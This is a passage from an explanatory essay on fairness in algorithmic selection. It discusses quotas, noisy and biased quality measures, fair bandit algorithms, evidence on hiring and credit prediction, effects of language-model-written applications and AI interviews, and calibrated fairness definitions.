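These conditions are demanding. Even with equal numbers of minority and majority candidates, the committee has to value minority candidates at little more than half their true quality before the quota helps. But this result depends heavily on the power law. If quality has an upper limit instead, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that with equal numbers, two finalists and a large enough pool, the quota helps under almost any bias, even one that only favors majority candidates in near-ties. They also show that adding finalists never makes a helpful quota harmful.

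The quota can raise expected quality even when it usually picks the weaker person. With unlimited bias and α = 0.3, the minority candidate is better than the finalist he or she replaces only 41 percent of the time. With δ = 1, the average still rises because the improvements are larger than the losses. Under a rule that compares individuals by true quality, a majority candidate who loses a place to someone weaker could fairly complain.

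Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from past offers. If equal numbers apply from each group, δ is 1, and one offer in five goes to the minority, the best estimate is β = 2. But this estimate depends on the model's assumption that the groups are equally good, which Friedler and colleagues call the "we're all equal" axiom. An unbiased firm whose minority candidates really were weaker could have the same record of offers.

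There is separate evidence of biased judgment. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022), which extends the model to people who belong to several affected groups, cites research that found higher salaries for men than for equally qualified women and stricter promotion standards for women in managerial positions. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) expresses the hope that such bias will fade as a panel sees how good the people it selected really are. This requires accurate measures of their performance, because a panel that reads biased reviews of the people it hired will become more certain of its mistake.

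Emelianov, Gast and colleagues show in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) that a quota can raise the quality of the people selected even if nobody is biased. In their model, the selector ranks everyone by raw score, and the scores are correct on average but noisier for one group, as in the employer's test above. They call this difference in noise "implicit variance" because selectors are often unaware of it. They suggest that one cause is lack of experience. From 2016 to 2020, only one of France's 40 largest companies had a woman as chief executive, so recruiters had few examples to learn from.

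They prove that if true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, selecting the same share of each group gives a higher average quality than ranking by raw score, unless exactly half of all applicants are selected, in which case the two policies coincide. Looser quotas give results between the two and are never worse than raw scores. One such quota is the American four-fifths guideline, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. The employer's example shows the effect when the groups are equally large and there are places for 10 percent of applicants.

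| Policy | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.36 |
| Same share of each group | 10% | 10% | 1.41 |
| Highest best estimates | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.42 |

The quota achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement without anyone having to know how noisy the scores are. It works by excluding the members of B whose high scores owe most to luck. It therefore benefits the group with more precise scores, which need not be the disadvantaged one. Emelianov and colleagues stress that the effect in their model depends on whether a group's scores are noisy, not on whether the group is a minority.

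An employer that already uses the best estimates can only lose by adopting the quota. In the example it loses about 1 percent of average quality. The follow-up paper *On fair selection in the presence of implicit and differential variance* (2022) proves a general limit on the loss. The benefit is also less certain when the employer first interviews a shortlist and learns each candidate's true quality. Emelianov and colleagues find that an equal-share shortlist helps when it is barely longer than the number of jobs or when it is very long. At lengths in between it can do harm, though much less than it helps in the other cases.

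Emelianov and colleagues do not claim that their result holds when scores are biased as well as noisy, and in the example it would fail if B's scores were also 0.77 too low. The bias would exactly cancel the advantage that B gets from noise. Ranking by raw score would then select the same people as ranking by best estimate, and the quota would lower quality.

Candidates may also respond to how the employer selects. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models candidates who choose how much effort to put in. If effort is equally hard for everyone and the reward is large enough, the group with noisier scores works harder, and the other group ends up underrepresented. But if effort is harder for one group, that group ends up underrepresented whichever group has the noisier scores.

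### When a higher score is a worse sign

Even when scores and outcomes are measured accurately, a selector can go wrong by assuming that a higher score is always better. *Meritocracy in the Face of Group Inequality* (Sethi and Somanathan, 2018) models performance as depending on unobservable ability and observable training. Training in turn depends on both ability and resources such as good schools. Someone with modest training from a poor school may therefore be more able, and do the job better, than someone with more training from a good school.

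In their example, two equally large groups have the same abilities, with 30 percent of each highly able. But only 10 percent of the disadvantaged group have good resources, compared with 30 percent of the advantaged group. There are positions for 10 percent of the population.

| Ability and resources | Rank by training | Rank by performance | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, good resources | 1 | 1 | 6% |
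| Low ability, good resources | 2 | 3 | 14% |
| High ability, poor resources | 3 | 2 | 24% |
| Low ability, poor resources | 4 | 4 | 56% |

The best selection takes the 6 percent with the most training, skips the 14 percent with the next most, and fills the remaining places from the third-highest level.

People will notice such a policy, and those at the second level can get ahead by getting less training. If they all drop to the third level, they mix with the people already there. At that level, 79 percent of the disadvantaged group are highly able, compared with only half of the advantaged group. If the mixed group still performs better than those who dropped down would have at the second level, a selector that considers only performance, and gives no weight to diversity, now does best by filling the remaining places entirely from the disadvantaged group, which ends up with 55 percent of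 all positions.

Sethi and Somanathan find that the best policy generally still depends on group membership even if the selector can commit to a policy in advance, and so avoid rewarding people for training less. They conclude that bans on considering group membership, such as California's Proposition 209, can prevent both affirmative action and selection on merit.

Meritocratic fairness handles this case better than a common cut-off score would. It defines quality as the expected outcome rather than the score, so the selector can skip the second level and must not prefer it to the third. But the algorithm has to be able to learn which levels have better expected outcomes, and RidgeFair could not do so with training as its only feature, for the same reason that it failed with years of experience.

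### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known real case of a mismeasured outcome is the American health care model described earlier, which used predicted costs to estimate patients' needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that removing the model's bias would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Of every 1,000 places in the program, 288 more would go to Black patients.

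Even if the bills were accurate, it was a mistake to treat them as a record of need. If a hospital used cost as its outcome, meritocratic fairness would require it to give two patients with the same expected cost the same chance of help, no matter how much sicker one of them was. In the notation used for credit scores, b is above zero here. A separate function for Black patients would have predicted their lower costs even more accurately.

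The study describes the algorithm as widely used and typical of the industry. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study's data came from a single academic medical center. The figures may therefore differ elsewhere.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have passed the model despite the mistake, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true if the hospital tests whether cost measures the use of care, but the model would fail a test of whether cost measures need.

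### Equal errors as a standard of fairness

One response to such cases is "error fairness", proposed in *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022). It requires prediction errors to be independent of everything about the candidates, whether or not the selector can observe it. It therefore covers any group that an algorithm systematically gets wrong, such as people who changed careers late, whereas most standards of this kind protect only groups listed in discrimination law.

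The paper suggests testing a model by computing its errors for candidates it was not trained on, then trying to predict those errors from the candidates' features. The violation is worse when the features explain more of the variation in the errors. The paper concedes that nobody can test for independence from unobserved features and that no real model is likely to meet the standard perfectly.

The proposed test would miss two of the problems above. It compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and in the first example the lender's records wrongly show a repayment rate of 0.60 for B. The lender also predicts 0.60, so the average error is zero. The paper treats this separately, as a bias in measurement rather than in prediction.

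The employer with the noisy test would also pass, because its estimates are right on average at every score in both groups. But it violates the full standard, because the variance of its errors is 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B. Among applicants with a true quality of 2, the average estimate is 1.6 in A but only 1.0 in B. This gap is unfair under error fairness but not under meritocratic fairness.

But equal errors are not always an improvement. The employer could achieve them by adding random noise to A's scores until they were as unreliable as B's. If it kept the same bar, only 8 percent of A would pass, and nobody in B would be better off.

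### Is a better outcome measure the remedy?

A defender of meritocratic fairness can reply that these examples are arguments for better measurement, not a different rule. If the lender gave everyone the same grace period, its records would show 0.70 for B and 0.65 for A, and FairBandits would work as promised. The health care case supports this reply. The hospitals could keep ranking patients by a predicted number, as long as it reflected illness instead of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

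The reply is right about outcome bias if a better measure exists, but choosing one still takes judgment. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, even using need rests on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program. If the program can't help some very sick patients, selecting people by even a perfect measure of illness will give places to the wrong people.

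To correct for unequal noise, the employer needs better information about B's applicants. A better outcome measure would not help, because the recorded outcomes were already accurate. If each applicant from B took two independent tests, the share of B that passed would rise from 8 to 11 percent. With four tests it would reach 13 percent, the same as in A. The rule gives the employer no reason to pay for these tests, since the present policy already satisfies it.

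Some selectors cannot get a better measure of quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue for the Rooney Rule because committees are often unwilling or unable to correct their own bias. A quota doesn't require anyone to know a particular candidate's true quality, but whoever imposes it has to know something about the groups as a whole, such as how large the bias is and whether the groups are equally good. Otherwise, the quota may lower the quality of the people selected.

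If the lender cannot measure the bias but can put a limit on it, it can widen B's interval to allow for it. FairBandits is fair as long as every interval contains the true quality. If the lender knows that B's records are too low by at most 0.10, it can extend B's interval upward by 0.10, much as Zhang and Wang allow for tampered outcomes by raising the threshold for telling two options apart. B's interval will then settle at 0.60 to 0.70, which includes A's 0.65, so the lender will toss a coin forever. It loses 0.025 repayments a day this way, half of what it loses by excluding B, and with high probability it never breaks the fairness rule for true quality. However, the limit has to come from evidence outside the loan book. If the lender guesses 0.02, the top of B's interval will fall toward 0.62, and B's applicants will again end up with no chance.

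## How well quality is measured in hiring, admissions and lending

Employers record performance ratings, colleges record grades, and lenders record missed payments. The features that selectors use predict each of these outcomes only moderately well. Most of the evidence comes from people the selectors accepted, so it is hard to say how accurate the predictions are for everyone else.

### Selection methods and job performance

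Psychologists who study hiring report the validity of a selection method as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. A candidate who interviews better than 84 percent of the others (one standard deviation above average) will, on average, perform 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 66 percent.

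For meritocratic fairness, it is more useful to know how often a method puts two candidates in the right order. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the better of two randomly chosen candidates has the higher score with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.42 this is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

For many years the standard estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. A 2022 reanalysis lowered most of them, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains what this means for employers. The table shows both sets of estimates, the share of candidate pairs each method would rank correctly if the newer estimates are right, and the gap between the average scores of white and Black candidates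 in standard deviations.

| Method | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Pairs in the right order | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 |
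| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

Many of the older estimates were too high because researchers overcorrected for missing data. When an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of its staff vary less than those of its applicants, which weakens the correlation with performance. Researchers therefore scaled the correlations up. But they based the size of the correction on studies that tested applicants and then followed the ones who were hired. About 80 percent of the studies behind the estimates had instead tested existing employees. Firms had almost never hired these people based on the test being studied, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have.

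Oh, Le and Roth object that selection can narrow the range of scores in such studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, for example in a firm that hired at most one applicant in ten, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test. But they think it implausible that the average study was like this.

The estimates are still changing. A review of 113 studies from this century put the validity of cognitive ability tests at only 0.23, perhaps because jobs now depend more on teamwork. Validity also varies widely between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80 percent of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer cannot assume its own interviews are as accurate as the average.

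All these figures describe how well a method predicts performance as the employer recorded it. In some studies, the record is a single overall rating, with no information about what raters were supposed to consider. One review put the reliability of performance measures at 0.61 for most staff but only 0.46 for managers, so more than half of the variation in managers' records is noise that a second measurement would not repeat.

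Researchers correct for this noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. The correction cannot remove bias in the outcome, such as when the help desk supervisors marked people down for a foreign accent. An interviewer who also marks them down will appear to predict performance better than one who doesn't.

Researchers would have to compare the later performance of people with equal scores to learn whether a method is less accurate for one group, because the gaps between white and Black candidates' scores do not show this. But the gaps affect who gets hired, because employers can choose among methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a combination of six methods has a validity of 0.61, which falls only to 0.56 if the employer gives the cognitive ability test no weight. Two employers could therefore predict performance almost equally well but rank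 the same candidates differently. Both could satisfy meritocratic fairness, because quality in Joseph and colleagues' sense depends on which features the employer uses. Even with a validity of 0.61, the combination would rank the weaker of two candidates first in 29 percent of pairs.

### A résumé screener that explores

An employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects anyone who uses old records to test a new way of choosing people.

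In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested two résumé-screening algorithms on 88,666 applications to a large American company. The applications were from 2016 to 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the probability that an interview would lead to a hire.

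Both algorithms trained on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then chose from the 39,947 applications that arrived in 2018 and 2019. The first picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second, a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, added a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviews that end in a hire |
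|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed to infer how these people would have done. The estimates are misleading if recruiters noticed something in the résumés that the algorithms' data left out.

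Li and colleagues checked whether recruiters could recognize promising people. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The few applicants whom the strict recruiters let through did no better in interviews than the many whom the lenient ones let through. They should have done better if recruiters could recognize promising people.

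UCB, which does not satisfy meritocratic fairness, produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than prediction alone, but it gave many more interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. When it could not use race, ethnicity or gender, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell to 14 percent, and the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most of the company's applicants were Asian, so when UCB could use race, it gave Asian applicants a smaller bonus because their group was already familiar.

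Neither algorithm was especially accurate for individuals. The prediction model ranked an interviewee who got the job above one who didn't 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This measure is called the AUC, or "area under the curve".

The study's main weakness is that it uses hiring as its outcome. A hire shows that the company wanted the applicant and that the applicant accepted, but not that the person was good at the job. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' decisions may be biased. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period. If anything, those whom the recruiters would have favored performed slightly worse, and those whom the algorithms scored highly performed slightly better. But they had all passed every stage of selection, so their ratings provide little evidence about the other applicants.

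### Test scores, school grades and college performance

First-year grades are the earliest outcome that colleges can record. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) used them in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* to study 14,620 students who enrolled between 2017 and 2023 at several of America's most selective private universities.

Among students of similar backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades about 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those with 1200, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. A perfect high school average of 4.0, compared with 3.2, predicted first-year grades less than 0.1 points higher. Test scores accounted for 19 percent of the variation in college grades, including differences between colleges and years, while high school grades accounted for 5 percent. Using both predicted college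 grades barely better than using test scores alone.

Friedman and colleagues also tested whether the same score means different things for students from different backgrounds. If applicants without tutors were often better than tutored ones with the same score, as in the earlier example, students from less advantaged schools should get higher college grades than others with the same score. They found no sign of this. At a score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had grades 0.03 points lower than other students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups had grades 0.11 points lower than other students with that score, about the difference that 100 SAT points would predict. A college that used first-year grades as the outcome and learned a separate function for these students would therefore rank them lower than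 their scores alone suggest.

One reason to be cautious about this result is that it covers only students who enrolled. A college that admits someone with a low score, such as 1200, has probably seen some other strength in the application, so low scorers who enroll may do better than other low scorers would. This would make the test look less predictive than it is. It could also distort the comparison between groups if the college looks for different strengths in each.

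The other reason is that the comparison assumes grades are accurate, although teachers may grade one group too harshly. Students from weaker schools may also need more than a year to catch up, and first-year grades would not reflect their later progress.

From 2021 to 2023, applicants could choose whether to show the colleges their test scores, and those who withheld them went on to earn about the same grades as students who scored 1290.

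High school grades are better predictors in other pools. Allensworth and Clark found that, among students from Chicago's public schools, grades predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Allensworth points out that her study covered high school students in general, before colleges had selected any of them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation has pushed many applicants to selective colleges close to the maximum of 4.0, so their grades no longer distinguish them. High school grades also partly reflect attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for getting top marks at an elite university. A college therefore cannot rely on a validity figure from a different pool of applicants or for a different outcome.

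Rejected college applicants usually study somewhere else, so researchers can track how they do later. Chetty, Deming and Friedman tracked applicants on waiting lists, and Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?* (2025) quotes their results. Test scores strongly predicted success after college. The three factors that gave applicants from rich families an advantage in admissions, including preference for the children of alumni, were either unrelated to later success or associated with less of it. If a college defines quality as later success, favoring applicants for these reasons can violate meritocratic fairness.

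But the same research found that attending one of these colleges instead of an average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by 50 percent. The earnings of rejected applicants therefore understate what they would have earned if the college had admitted them.

### Noisier credit scores

Lenders have a more objective outcome to measure, which is whether a borrower misses payments. The best evidence on how accuracy differs between groups comes from *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which links the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records and marketing data. The paper examines how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

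Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, but more than 90 percent of applicants had some other loan or credit card. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on one of these in the two years after applying. Among people who got a mortgage, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage itself.

The credit score's AUC, the probability that it ranks a good borrower above a bad one, was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A 7 percent reduction would, for example, lower an AUC of 85 percent to 79 percent.

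A second method gave similar results. American regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an exam. Blattner and Nelson used these periods to study borrowers who would normally have been narrowly rejected. They combined this evidence with other data in a model of mortgage lending and estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

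Blattner and Nelson found that neither using a separate model for each population nor giving the smaller groups more weight did much to reduce the gap in accuracy. They tested several kinds of model, using up to 219 variables from each credit report. The problem was mostly in the data. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short credit histories, few kinds of loan or a past default, and these differences explained about half of the gap.

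Such unequal noise can hurt strong applicants from the noisier group even when the lender satisfies the rule, as the previous section showed. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would reduce the disparities in mortgage approval by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose rejections were mistakes even by the lenders' own standards. The problem also tends to persist, because people who cannot get credit cannot build the credit history that would make their scores more accurate.

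These estimates are limited because Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses, and income from a credit bureau's formula. Some lenders also don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus, so if one group uses such lenders more often, the data miss more of its defaults. The AUC can't detect a bias that shifts a whole group's scores equally, because it compares people within the group. It would stay the same if everyone in the group had a score 50 points too low.

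### How far exploration can supply the missing outcomes

A bandit algorithm has an advantage over these studies because it can choose people in order to learn about them. FairBandits picks at random from the applicants it cannot yet rank, so the people it picks are a representative sample of that group, and their outcomes are a sound guide to how the others would have done.

This works only if the algorithm makes the final choice. Li and colleagues could update their models only with applicants the company had interviewed. In their example, an algorithm selects 50 theater majors for interviews, but recruiters interview only five of them. If the recruiters picked the best five for reasons that are not in the data, the algorithm will overestimate theater majors in general. An employer that used FairBandits but let its recruiters overrule the lottery would have the same problem.

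The bandit model also assumes that the selector sees the outcome of each choice before making the next one. If a lender starts without data, makes one loan a day and waits two years to see whether each borrower defaults, FairBandits will choose the first 730 borrowers by lottery before it has any outcomes to use. An employer or a college may have to wait longer, and by the time the outcomes arrive, the job or the pool of applicants may have changed.

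Selectors and researchers usually record an earlier outcome instead of waiting. Blattner and Nelson count defaults within two years, although a mortgage can run for thirty. Friedman and colleagues use first-year grades, and Li and colleagues use a decision that the company makes before the person starts work. An algorithm trained on early outcomes will become good at predicting them, but it cannot be used to determine whether they are related to the later outcomes that matter more.

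Random errors in subjective outcomes, such as performance ratings, make the algorithm learn more slowly. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.46, an employer needs about twice as many hires to estimate a group's average performance as precisely as it could with error-free ratings. Given enough time, exploration can overcome random errors, but it can't correct bias in the measured outcomes.

### Applications written by language models

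A feature that predicts quality well can stop doing so. Before ChatGPT, a cover letter written for a particular job showed that the applicant had made some effort. Language models can now produce such a letter in seconds, so it is weaker evidence of effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade how closely proposals were tailored to the job and checked a small sample of its grades against human readers' grades. They also used click data to see how long applicants spent on the job post and the proposal.

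Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, this had fallen to about $15. The earlier preference made sense, since applicants who spent more time wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones came from applicants who had spent less time. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job successfully.

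Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from their proposals. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Employers were not worse off, because wages also fell.

These percentages come from a model of the market, not from observed changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert also had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from workers' bids and effort, assuming that more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal.

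Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website introduced its AI tool in April 2023. They used 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from January to September of that year. They compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after the launch, because only certain paid memberships included it. Using the tool made cover letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and it fell more for employers with recent hiring experience. Employers relied more on workers' records on the website, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 percent.

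Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. This does not rule out the losses that Galdin and Silbert simulated, because most of those losses fell on able workers. Whether a worker finishes a job is also a crude measure of quality, and the data end five months after the launch.

A change like this could mislead a fair bandit algorithm. One that had learned from thousands of applications written before ChatGPT would have narrow confidence intervals around a relationship that no longer existed, and it would keep favoring tailored letters until new outcomes outweighed the old ones. Relying on work history is safer but puts newcomers, who have none, at a disadvantage.

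Having a language model read the applications can also introduce error. If the model favors text that it wrote itself, two equally good applicants will get different scores because they used different software, and someone who wrote without help may come last. An employer could test for this by having several models and a person write up the same qualifications and comparing the scores. An algorithm that learned from job performance would eventually lose this bias, but a language model that only grades applications gets no feedback that would correct it.

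### Interviews by AI

An employer can also use AI to collect better information about applicants. Jabarian and Henkel tested this in an experiment with a recruitment firm. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports a sample of 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines. After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and a standardized test, and decided whom to hire.

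According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. These percentages refer to all applicants, including those who never got an offer. The number who started and the number who stayed rose by almost the same percentage, so the share of new employees who stayed hardly changed. The AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters find a larger number of suitable people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

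They attribute the improvement to more structured and consistent interviews, which collected more relevant information. This fits the estimates for hiring methods, in which structured interviews are much more accurate than unstructured ones.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of old records, because the groups of applicants were alike to begin with. It shows which kind of interview produced more hires who stayed, but not whether recruiters ranked any two applicants correctly, because the people they rejected have no outcomes. Thirty days is also a short time to judge an employee, and averages over all applicants can hide differences between groups.

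### What swapping names on résumés can show

Researchers often test for hiring discrimination by sending employers applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a different race or gender, and comparing the responses. This method doesn't require data on how applicants later perform. Li and colleagues cite a large study that used it and found discrimination against Black applicants at various American companies. The same test is easy to run on a language model, which can grade thousands of pairs of applications.

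If an employer can learn nothing about job performance from the name, the two applicants in a pair have the same quality by construction. The test therefore checks one requirement of meritocratic fairness, that applicants of equal quality get equal chances, even if nobody knows what their quality is.

An audit that swaps the names on otherwise identical résumés cannot check whether a better applicant has at least as good a chance as a worse one. A screener that picks at random passes on average, and so does one that ignores names but always prefers the weaker résumé. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one screening model which found that the two features it favored most were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Swapping names would have exposed the first preference but not the second. To find out whether lacrosse players are better at the job, the employer needs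 to compare their performance with that of people who never played.

A screener can also fail a name-swapping test without breaking the 2016 version of the rule, which allows a separate function for each population. A college that used first-year grades as its outcome and followed the pattern in Friedman and colleagues' data would give different ratings to two students with the same test score if they belonged to different racial or ethnic groups. These ratings would fail the name-swapping test, and many people would call them discrimination. But the college's own records would support the ratings, unless the grades were biased.

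## Fair chances when merit is uncertain

An employer that always hires the candidate with the better interview will often give the better worker no chance of getting the job. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) see uncertainty about merit as a primary cause of unfair selection. They treat grades, test scores and references only as noisy signals of merit, which in hiring means how well someone will do the job. A selector can use these signals to estimate the probability of each level of merit for each applicant. These probabilities form a posterior distribution.

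Their axiom is that if A's merit is at least as high as B's with probability ρ or more, a fair selector treats A at least as well as B with probability ρ or more. Suppose two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The difference is weak evidence that the first is better, but a selector that always picks the first treats it as conclusive. As evidence accumulates, ρ approaches 1, and the axiom becomes the familiar principle that a worse applicant should not get better treatment.

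### A 60 percent probability of being better

Suppose an employer has one job to fill, and there is a 60 percent chance that A is better than B. If ties are impossible, there is a 40 percent chance that B is better. The axiom then requires at least a 60 percent chance of the job for A and at least a 40 percent chance for B, so the employer must hold a 60/40 lottery. Meritocratic fairness has different requirements depending on why the employer is unsure.

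The employer may have too few records. Suppose everyone with an application like A's performs at one level and everyone with an application like B's at another, but the employer has hired only a few of each. The confidence intervals overlap, so Joseph and colleagues require a coin toss. A 60/40 lottery would break their rule with probability 0.4, because it favors A and there is a 0.4 probability that B is better. More hires will remove this uncertainty. If the probability that A is better rises to 0.9, the axiom's lottery shifts to 90/10. Their rule keeps the chances at 50/50 until the intervals separate, and then the employer may choose A every time.

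Alternatively, the employer may have thousands of records, but people with the same application may perform differently. Suppose the performance of people with applications like A's averages 5.36 and that of people with applications like B's averages 5.00, both with a standard deviation of 1. If performance is normally distributed, A will outperform B with probability 0.6, and hiring more people like them won't change that. The employer knows both expected outcomes, so the rule of Joseph and colleagues lets it choose A with certainty. The axiom still requires a 60/40 lottery unless the employer learns something new about these two people, for example by giving them a trial week.

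| Why the employer is unsure | Singh and colleagues' axiom | Meritocratic fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records | 60/40, shifting toward the better applicant as records accumulate | 50/50 until the intervals separate, then anything up to 100/0 |
| People with the same application differ | 60/40, however many records there are | Anything from 50/50 to 100/0 |

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is large in the lending example, where salaried applicants repay 80 percent of the time and self-employed applicants 75 percent. Suppose the lender defines merit as the repayment rate of the whole category, and its records match the true rates. The probability that salaried applicants are better is then about 0.80 after 100 loans to each category and about 0.97 after 500. The lottery soon favors them heavily, while FairBandits would keep choosing between the categories with equal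 probability for more than 20,000 loans to each. But if merit means whether a particular person will repay, the lottery stays close to even no matter how many loans the lender makes.

### Calibrated fairness

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* makes this permanent lottery a definition. A policy is calibrated if it chooses each arm with a probability equal to the probability that the arm's outcome on that occasion would be the highest, with ties broken at random. The salaried applicant would repay and the self-employed one default with probability 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. Both would repay or both default with probability 0.65. The salaried applicant's chance is therefore

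0.20 + 0.65/2 = 0.525.

Even a lender that knew both repayment rates exactly would have to give the loan to the self-employed applicant on 47.5 percent of days.

The paper objects that the rule of Joseph and colleagues lets a selector always choose from a group that is only slightly better on average, even though many of its members are worse than members of other groups. The paper notes that this objection does not apply if the application removes all uncertainty about how well a person will do.

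In the paper's example, one arm always yields 1, and the other yields 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Calibrated fairness gives the first arm a 60 percent chance, and the rule allows this because the first arm's expected outcome is higher (1 versus 0.8). If the second arm's good outcome were 3 instead of 2, its expected outcome would be 1.2. The rule would then forbid giving the first arm the higher chance, but calibrated fairness would still require it, so no policy could satisfy both.

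Singh and colleagues face the same difficulty with research grants. Suppose one project will certainly produce ordinary results and another has a 1 percent chance of changing its field. A fully fair funder could not choose the second project more than 1 percent of the time, however valuable a breakthrough would be. They reply that a funder who wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of producing one. This solves the problem but removes much of the randomness from selection. If merit is a probability, not knowing whether a project will succeed is no longer uncertainty about its merit. The only uncertainty left comes from having limited data to estimate that probability. This definition of merit is close to the definition of quality that Joseph and colleagues use.

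A learning algorithm cannot be calibrated from the start, because the distributions of outcomes are still unknown. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* therefore adds up how far each arm's chance of being picked falls short of what calibration requires, over all arms and rounds. Its algorithm first gives every arm an equal chance. It then simulates an outcome for each arm from the evidence so far and picks the arm with the highest one. For k arms and T rounds, the total shortfall is at most of order (kT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. As with the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero, but individual rounds can still be unfair.

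### From two applicants to a ranking

Employers often rank many applicants and interview those at the top. Singh and colleagues call a way of ranking φ-fair if, for every applicant x and every number k,

P(x is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ · P(x is among the k best).

The second probability comes from the posterior. If an applicant has a 30 percent chance of being among the ten best and φ is 0.8, the employer must rank that applicant in the top ten at least 24 percent of the time. The requirement ranges from no constraint when φ is 0 to full fairness when φ is 1.

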